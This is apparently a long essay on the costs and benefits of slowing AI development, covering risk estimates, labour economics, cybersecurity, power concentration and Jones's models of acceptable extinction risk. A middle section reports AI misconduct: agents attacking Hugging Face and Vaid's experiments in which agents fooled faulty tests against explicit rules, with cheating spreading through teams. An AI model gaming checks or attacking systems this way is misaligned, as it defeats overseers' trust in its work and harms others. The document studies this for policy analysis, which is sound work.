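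No base rate exists for such a catastrophe. Christiano says no quantitative model or reference class (a set of similar past events) would distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 50 percent one. Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Irving could not narrow the risk further than 10 to 90 percent and eventually decided that the honest thing was to take the middle, 50 percent, as Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports. His estimate reflects how little anyone knows, and a reader who takes it as a forecast from specialised knowledge gives it too much weight.

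Without firm evidence, estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the event, while AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2 percent on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. Lists of estimates also conflict on individual figures such as Hinton's, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives as 50 percent.

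Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so worried people might have been more likely to answer. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median was still 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists did not produce the result. These respondents are not strong authorities either, since they had hardly considered the question. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* questions the reliance on industry insiders, whose estimates journalists repeat because people who build AI supposedly know best. Knowing how to train a model is relevant, but it does not make someone good at forecasting.

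### What today's models have done

Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 went almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun blames poor isolation and says the agents did what their designers built them to do. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, but human mistakes like this one are already a premise of the argument that people could lose control of AI.

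A single incident cannot show how often such incidents happen. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions by their models. Nobody can estimate the risk from that count without knowing how many actions the models took in total and how serious the problematic ones were.

Controlled experiments are more informative. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

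Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

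Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always labelled as rejected, 59 cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, but it reached only 12 percent where honest agents posted warnings.

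Other results are more reassuring. In small teams, one honest warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2, as long as the record did not show the cheat as accepted. When the networks moved on to another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only that one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

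These experiments show models knowingly breaking an explicit rule. They also show that correcting one agent may come too late once others have seen what it did, and that tests of single agents can miss behaviour that appears in groups. There was no sign of agents seeking power. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The results raise the probability that developers will struggle to control large groups of capable agents, but not by an amount we can calculate.

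Current evidence is weakest for AI's ability to take over. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. That finding applies only to those systems, so each stronger generation will need a new assessment.

Irving doubts that even good results from current models would carry over to models that are better than their human supervisors. He told Reed that he expects a "phase shift" at that point, and that none of today's data comes from beyond it. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers had trained it fairly well to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is trying to make up for the missing data with mathematical theory and small experiments that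 imitate the problems of supervising a model smarter than its supervisors. Amodei is more hopeful. By Irving's account, Amodei argued as early as 2018 or 2019 that good behaviour would generalise as models grew. Amodei now calls current models a rich source of insight into alignment, and thinks that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

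## Disruption short of catastrophe, and why its speed matters

AI can do a great deal of harm while working as its owners intend. An employer can use it to replace most of the staff, and a government can use it to watch every citizen. Neither case involves a system escaping human control, so estimates of the probability of catastrophe mostly leave such harms out. These harms still matter in deciding whether to delay, because the damage depends partly on how quickly people and institutions can adjust.

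### Work

Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs, and most people who lost their jobs eventually found others. But an accountant may need years to train for a different occupation, and the companies that will hire former accountants may not exist yet. If machines take over work faster than people can retrain and new employers can appear, the number of people without comparable jobs keeps growing. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) calls the extreme case a "jobless boom", in which output soars while much of the population becomes unemployable. He thought in February 2026 that the evidence fitted gradual adoption better.

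The US labour market as a whole still shows little sign of such a boom. Unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but added an average of 70,000 a month over the year, compared with 9,700 in 2025. AI investment had raised hiring in factories and construction. Some hardship is not visible in the low unemployment rate. In November, 178,000 people left the workforce, and 28 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026).

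SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, unemployment should have risen most in the occupations it can do best.

Young workers are the exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to follow people aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in highly exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. That left the exposed group 19 percent behind, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

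Part of this gap has causes other than AI. It shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Hiring in exposed occupations also began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. But interest rates don't easily explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after they had peaked. European figures conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14 percent fall in full-time employment among 20- to 24-year-olds in exposed occupations, while the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people across the bloc. AI probably explains some of the American gap, but nobody knows how much.

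Forecasts for later years diverge, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), because people disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread and how fast new jobs will appear. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this as a race between automation and capital. When machines take over a task, the displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. New machines and buildings push wages up again, because each remaining worker then has more equipment to work with. Let a be the yearly rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks, c the long-run growth rate of capital, and σ, as in the weak-links model, the ease of substituting one task for another. Wages then grow at the following rates:

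- a / (1 − σ), if a is at most (1 − σ)c
- (c − a) / σ, if a is between (1 − σ)c and c

If automation proceeds faster than c, wages collapse and then stagnate. Korinek and Suh's simulations set σ to 0.5 and c to 18 percent a year. With these values, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year raises wages by 2 percent a year, and automating 9 percent raises them by 18 percent. Wages grow more slowly if automation is faster than that, by only 6 percent a year when it reaches 15 percent. The assumed 18 percent growth in capital is extremely fast. If capital could grow only 4 percent a year, automating more than 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year would make wages collapse.

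These formulas assume that some tasks always remain for people. If machines can eventually do every task, slower progress only postpones a collapse in wages. Wages collapse after about three years in the simulation where full automation takes five years, and somewhat before full automation in the one where it takes twenty. A society could choose to reserve some tasks for people, for instance by insisting on human judges and priests, and with enough such jobs wages keep growing. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

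Nine years is short by historical standards. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studied Americans who in 1985 held routine jobs, such as data entry or welding, that machines then took over. The economy grew strongly over the next fifteen years, but the paper estimates that these workers' incomes fell by 12 percent and did not recover until about 2025. Only about 2.7 percent of them moved into other kinds of work each year.

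An invented example shows what a slower pace would change. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers lose their jobs to AI, spread evenly over T years, and each year a share r of those still waiting finds comparable work. The number waiting at the end is

N = 20 × (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

| Share finding comparable work each year | Losses spread over 5 years | Losses spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 12.6 | 4.9 |
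| 2.7 percent | 18.7 | 15.5 |

Taking 20 years instead of 5 cuts the number of workers waiting by more than half if they move on quickly, but by only about a sixth if they move as slowly as the routine workers did. Slowing down therefore helps much more when retraining works, but Barr calls the record of efforts to help displaced workers discouraging.

Spreading job losses over more years lowers the peak but does not by itself reduce the total time workers spend waiting for new jobs. If 20 percent of those still waiting find work each year, each displaced worker waits five years on average under either schedule, or 100 years in total for the 20 workers. Retirement can reduce that total. Suppose careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread, and companies leave retirees' jobs unfilled before laying anyone off. If the cuts take 5 years, 2.5 of the 20 workers retire and 17.5 lose their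 jobs. If they take 20 years, 10 retire and 10 lose their jobs. But leaving those jobs unfilled means fewer openings for people leaving school or university, which is the pattern in the American payroll data.

Companies have little reason to choose the slower schedule. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every company that sells to them. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), one of ten competing companies saves the whole wage when it automates a job but bears only a tenth of the lost spending, so all ten automate too much. The result reverses if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, but in the past they have usually suffered large and lasting losses. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes how the lost spending could grow into a financial crisis if AI improves quickly while institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little.

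Lehr and Restrepo estimate, however, that slower technical progress brings no overall gain, either for routine jobs or for the American industries that lost out to Chinese imports, because it also lowers output. A temporary tax on automation does better in their model, turning routine workers' loss into a small gain if it is set at 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade and lower after that. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, also favour slowing automation through policy, because displaced workers cannot borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime.

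These results favour slowing the replacement of workers by AI rather than the development of models, since a tax on replacing staff need not hold back medical research. But Lehr and Restrepo studied changes that took decades and left most occupations unaffected. If AI threatened most jobs within five years, displaced workers would have few occupations to move into, and a 10 percent tax might do little to deter a company whose AI cost a hundredth of a salary. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation on the way to AGI could bring workers significant gains, though society would give up a growing share of output.

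### Whether adoption is slow enough already

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody needs to slow AI down for the sake of workers, because society already slows it down. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expect its large effects to arrive "on the timescale of decades". In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it and from their spread through society. A language model is an invention. Somebody has to turn it into a product, such as a code editor, before people can learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. A model's test scores measure only the invention stage.

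Radiology is their best example. About a decade ago, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employs 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton made that remark. Adoption elsewhere is limited. In the most conservative American survey, about 20 percent of companies use AI, and according to SIEPR, most adopters use it in only one or two parts of the business or only occasionally.

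If this pattern lasts, a deliberate slowdown would do little for workers, but it may not last. Generative AI spread through workplaces after 2022 about as fast as computers did after IBM launched its PC, by one estimate that Barr cites. A model that can do a whole job also requires less reorganisation than a tool that helps with part of one. Existing companies may adapt slowly and then lose their customers to new companies with hardly any staff. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models this possibility. In its model, unemployment can rise gradually and then jump when a small improvement in AI makes companies that employ only humans unable to compete. Stable labour-market figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what a much stronger AI would do. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is convincing for today's tools, but much less so for superintelligence, which could do much of the reorganising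 itself.

### Attack and defence

An attacker can use AI against a hospital before the hospital adopts AI itself. The attacker needs only one flaw in the hospital's software to break in, while keeping attackers out requires somebody to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get every user to install it. AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than it has sped up this whole repair process.

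By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 percent.

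Models can also carry out whole attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-guarded company might be harder to break into.

Attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, the same share as before the surge. Because more flaws are now recorded, that share amounts to roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 the year before. AI may favour defenders in the long run, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and developers can search new software with the same models before releasing it. The danger is greatest in the years before defenders catch up.

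Slower development can reduce this harm, not just postpone it. Each stronger model exposes flaws that earlier ones missed. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double every five months. A hospital that takes a year to replace an old computer system therefore faces models about five times as capable by the time it finishes. If doubling took a year, they would be only twice as capable. A pause would not protect software against models that attackers can already use, and it would help only if companies spent the time on repairs.

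Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks the worst biological threats could prove far harder to contain than hacking, since defenders start well behind and many more people could be harmed. A software company can send out a repair overnight, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach billions of people. Delay would only postpone this danger unless governments used the time to detect outbreaks better and produce vaccines faster.

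### Power in a few hands

In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, the economy grows by 18 percent a year after wages collapse. That growth would be more than enough to make every displaced worker richer than before, but the income would go to the owners of the machines. Workers would receive a share only if the owners or the government gave them one.

Amodei fears that AI could also let a small group take power outright. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but a fully automated drone army might obey them all. AI could also combine data people have already given to private companies and work out the most intimate details of every citizen's life. He sees companies as a threat too, and recalls the East India Company, which acquired many of the powers of a state. He thinks a country with a three-year lead in AI could be like a Second World War army facing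 medieval swordsmen. Amodei runs one of the companies that could gain such power, so his warning about companies goes against his own interest. But his call to deny advanced chips to China is in line with that interest, since Chinese companies compete with his.

The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead creates. If capability doubles every four months, a company that is six months ahead has models 2.8 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If doubling takes a year, its models are only 1.4 times as capable. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would make a sudden seizure of power harder. It would also give legislatures more time to act, which Amodei notes can take Congress several years. His proposals include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving anyone facing government action a right to advice from an AI at least as capable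 as the one the government uses against them.

However, the rules and agencies used to slow AI could also concentrate power. An agency that can block models can favour the government's friends, and Amodei wants safeguards against this even in his own plan for such an agency. The largest companies can also meet expensive rules more easily. Fist and colleagues therefore want to avoid any regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Unless the rules bind the leading developers as well as everyone else, and somebody uses the extra time to limit what the owners of AI may do, slower development only delays the point at which the same few organisations take control.

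### When institutions no longer need people

Almost everyone could also lose power without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that governments and markets serve people fairly well today, partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for more than a century, and consumer spending, which comes largely out of that pay, makes up about 70 percent.

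AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose little money by neglecting its citizens' education. If machines also did police work, the government would no longer have to worry that officers might refuse to fire on a crowd. People could still vote, but the officials they elected might rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out.

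Each change would make the next one easier. Companies that profited from replacing people would have more money to influence politics and public opinion, and competitors that kept humans in charge would lose business to them. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so aligning each system with its developers' intentions would not prevent it. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities. If the loss of influence is permanent, it is a catastrophe in the sense of the previous section, even without a takeover.

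The evidence for all this is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue don't need their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. They also cite the history of Europe and East Asia, where governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to expand schooling and political rights. But a government's dependence on its citizens is only part of the explanation. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its governments still answer to voters. Institutions that people build while they have influence can apparently outlast some of the conditions that produced them, though no country has yet stopped needing human labour altogether.

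Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that strengthens the trend but none that resists it. People threatened with irrelevance would organise, protest and vote for restrictions, perhaps long before superintelligence arrived, because they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. This makes it less likely that people would lose power smoothly. But it is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička thinks the reaction could include major social conflict. Strikes also lose their force against an employer that needs no workers, so resistance is most likely to succeed while institutions still depend on people.

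Slower development would mostly postpone this harm. The harm Kulveit and colleagues describe arises once institutions no longer need people, however long that takes. A gradual change may even provoke less resistance than a sudden one, because each step looks small and the economy appears to thrive. The extra years would reduce the harm only if people used them to secure income and rights that do not depend on their work. Amodei mentions one possible tool, universal capital accounts, which would give everyone a share of the wealth AI produces. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could take these accounts away, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

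## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction requires an exchange rate between income and life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, co-author of the weak-links model, supplies one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in a journal a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In his model, an imaginary planner acts for all of humanity and decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone in any given year. The planner then switches the AI off, and if humanity survives, people keep the income they have reached. Jones made up the yearly risks in his examples because he wanted to find out what the planner's decision depends on.

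### The stopping rule

Economists typically value an American life at about $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Jones calls this exchange rate v.

Let g be the growth rate while the AI runs, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and T the number of years the planner runs it. Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, of someone who consumes c a year, with death counting as zero. If consumption starts at c₀, the planner chooses T to maximise

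e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years, and the second is the wellbeing that survivors enjoy afterwards. Running the AI a little longer lowers the first and raises the second. The two effects cancel when δ · u(c) = g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one extra dollar. Rearranging this gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g / δ

The planner should therefore stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate g divided by the yearly risk δ. If g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, one more year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and brings an expected loss of 6 percent, so the planner continues. If δ is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and the planner never starts.

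How long the planner carries on in the first case depends on how v changes as people get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c/c₀. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold (a logarithm of 4), which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

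The time the planner runs the AI falls gradually from 40 years to none as the yearly risk rises. At a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, the planner runs it for just under seven years and accepts a total risk of about 10 percent. At 0.5 percent, the planner runs it for 140 years, and the total risk is 50 percent. Lowering the yearly risk can therefore lead this planner to accept more risk overall.

The rule is just as sensitive to growth. At 5 percent growth, the top of Moll and Imas's baseline range, the planner would not start even if the yearly risk were only 1 percent.

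### How quickly extra income loses its value

Log utility is only one assumption about diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra unit of income adds less wellbeing than the one before. Economists measure its strength with γ, the curvature of utility. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 (log utility), a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

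If γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. With today's consumption set at 1 and γ at 2, Jones's formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The value of a year of life is then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner stops at that point, after 4.5 years, having accepted a total risk of 4 percent. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of 2 percent.

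Jones also considers a one-time choice between adopting AI permanently and never using it, with all the extinction risk falling at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk that the planner would accept.

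| Curvature (γ) | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10 percent growth does. It raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would produce about half of that gain anyway.

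The right value of γ is hard to establish. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2025) cites studies finding that when income rises by 1 percent, the value people place on their lives rises by 0.5 to 1 percent. In Jones's framework, this implies a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. European estimates fit this range. According to *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), Europeans have about half the American income per head, and studies value their lives at about half the American figure. If γ were 2, their lives would be valued at about a fifth of the American figure.

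However, applying such a low γ to extinction leads to an absurd result. With γ between 0.3 and 0.8, v falls as people get richer, so with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, v never reaches 10. The planner therefore runs the AI forever, even though this makes extinction certain. Jones finds it similarly unappealing that with γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. The studies that Lashkari cites compare people with ordinary incomes, so they provide little evidence about how much somebody would gain from being 55 times richer.

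Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) reports Philip Trammell's objection to the idea that wellbeing has a ceiling. Somebody with unlimited money today can buy medicines and electronics that did not exist a thousand years ago, so new inventions may keep raising the ceiling. That would make growth worth more risk than the table allows. But the studies of income and the value of life are too far from the case in question to justify a one-in-three gamble, and a planner who doubts them should refuse to accept more than a few percent risk of extinction for income alone.

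### Why longer lives change the answer

The planner becomes much bolder if AI also lowers the death rate. With γ at 2, total welfare is

7/r − 1/(r + g)

where g is again the growth rate and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the wellbeing of the whole population. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. Here r is 1 percent plus the death rate, because people who die no longer enjoy anything.

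Without AI, r and g are both 2 percent and welfare is 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, welfare rises to 342, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, r falls to 1.5 percent, welfare rises to 458, and the limit becomes 29 percent. If AI halved the death rate but growth stayed at 2 percent, the limit would be 26 percent. Nearly all of the planner's willingness to take risks therefore comes from the extra years of life.

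Extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, but a second century of life can be as good as the first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a set of lecture slides, Jones remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy high living standards. His model treats a death from AI the same as a death from cancer, so the planner compares the deaths AI might cause with those it might prevent.

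These limits depend on medical gains that may be smaller or slower than Jones assumes. If AI cut the death rate by a quarter instead of half, the limit at γ = 2 would fall from 29 to 17 percent. If the death rate did not fall until ten years after launch, the limit would fall only to about 26 percent, because the planner also counts people who will live later.

With γ at 2, the 5 percent risk that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey is slightly more than growth alone could justify, but far below the limit if AI halves the death rate. Irving's 50 percent is too high in both cases. Disagreements about building superintelligence may therefore be mainly about whether it would cure ageing. Bostrom assumes far longer lives and arrives at much higher limits.

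### How much future people count

Jones's planner counts future people, but at a discount rate of 2 percent, the wellbeing of the whole population a century from now gets only about 14 percent of the weight of today's. Such discounting can produce strange advice. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that with any positive discount rate, the immediate gains from faster growth may outweigh an extinction that is certain to come later.

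If AI's only benefit is higher income, a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious. With γ at 2, when Jones reduces the discount rate r from 2 to 0.55 percent, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As r approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because extinction would forfeit an almost unlimited future.

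If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent. This is because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a planner with a low discount rate gives great weight to these additional people. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population only once, and the planner accepts a risk of at most 50 percent. The 91 percent figure therefore depends on a population advantage that keeps growing, which is a much stronger assumption than longer lives.

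The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but only extinction leaves nobody to have children or rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and that accounting for this could lower the limits on acceptable risk.

### If waiting makes AI safer

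In Jones's main examples, the risk is the same whenever the planner adopts AI. He notes that safety research might lower it, in which case the planner may do better to wait until further research no longer helps. A risk below his limit therefore makes adopting AI now better than never adopting it, but adopting it later could be better still. For example, with γ at 2, 10 percent growth and half the deaths, a risk of 20 percent today would be well under the limit of 29 percent. But waiting five years would be better than adopting AI now if it brought the risk below about 18.7 percent.

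Houlden adds safety progress to the model, and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. Ordinary growth alone makes the planner more cautious, because switching the AI off no longer means giving up all growth. If γ is close to 1 and the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

Houlden then tests a six-month pause, assuming that AI would bring 30 percent growth and that the pause would lower the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause improves welfare only if γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases the planner loses up to about 0.4 percent, because the benefits of growth arrive later. A planner with a higher γ would run the AI only briefly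 and take little risk in total, so cutting that risk by a tenth saves few lives.

Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. With γ close to 1 and a 10 percent fall, the best pause was 5 years, or 13 years at a lower discount rate. With γ at 2 or 3, the original results showed no pause.

That last result was wrong. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction saying that the code had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With new code, pausing is worthwhile in cases where the original table had no pause. If γ is 2, the discount rate is 2 percent and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause is about 14 years, which brings the yearly risk down to 0.25 percent. The planner then runs the AI for about six years and accepts a total risk of 1.5 percent, compared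 with two and a half years and 2.4 percent without a pause. The pause raises welfare by about 1 percent.

In the corrected results, people who gain little from extra income have a reason to pause if safety improves fast enough, because a long pause lets them use AI for longer at less risk. The original results suggested they had no reason to pause. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally.

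### How much to spend on safety

Besides waiting, society can lower the risk by spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and works out how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of around 0.3 percent.

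How much of that $100,000 is worth spending depends on how well the money works. Let s be the share of income spent on safety. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is now the one-time risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the right-hand side comes to 1.8 percent.

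In the full model, the best share of output to spend on safety is much larger. In the main case, the danger is ten years away and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, half of which safety work could remove. Spending an entire year's output on safety would remove half of that removable part. If only the interests of people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which reduces the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Also giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the share to 29.5 percent.

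Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. But in a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, spending nothing would be best if the risk in the main case were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The case for large spending therefore depends on finding effective safety work, and effectiveness is much harder to establish than the value of a life. Jones still thinks the right amount is far above current spending, and told Gilson (2026) that it should be at least 1 percent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

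Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly more, but doubts that governments will spend on this scale. Her test case is defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. American spending on it implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark in Jones's calculation. Spending is this low even though 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be the space agency's top priority. One possible reason is that deflecting an asteroid protects every country, so the country that pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

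### Many decision-makers instead of one

No planner decides for all of humanity. Jones told Gilson that competing companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company expects its rivals to continue even if it slows down, and it may believe that it is safer than they are.

Suppose five companies each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of extinction and 2 points to growth. Together they produce 10 percent growth and a 2 percent risk, which the planner would refuse. But suppose taking part raises one company owner's income by 5 percent a year. If the owner also values a year of life at six years' consumption, the added risk is only as bad for the owner as losing 2.4 percent of a year's consumption. The owner takes part because he or she doesn't count the danger to everyone else. Jones suggests taxing AI chips and using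 the money for safety research.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poor people may also accept more, since extra income is worth more to them. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. At 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk, the average American would never start the AI, while the poorer person would run it for about five years. These differences make an international agreement to slow down harder to reach. Chevalier expects that countries with more to gain from immediate growth may take extra risks while others hold back.

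## The best launch date for people alive today

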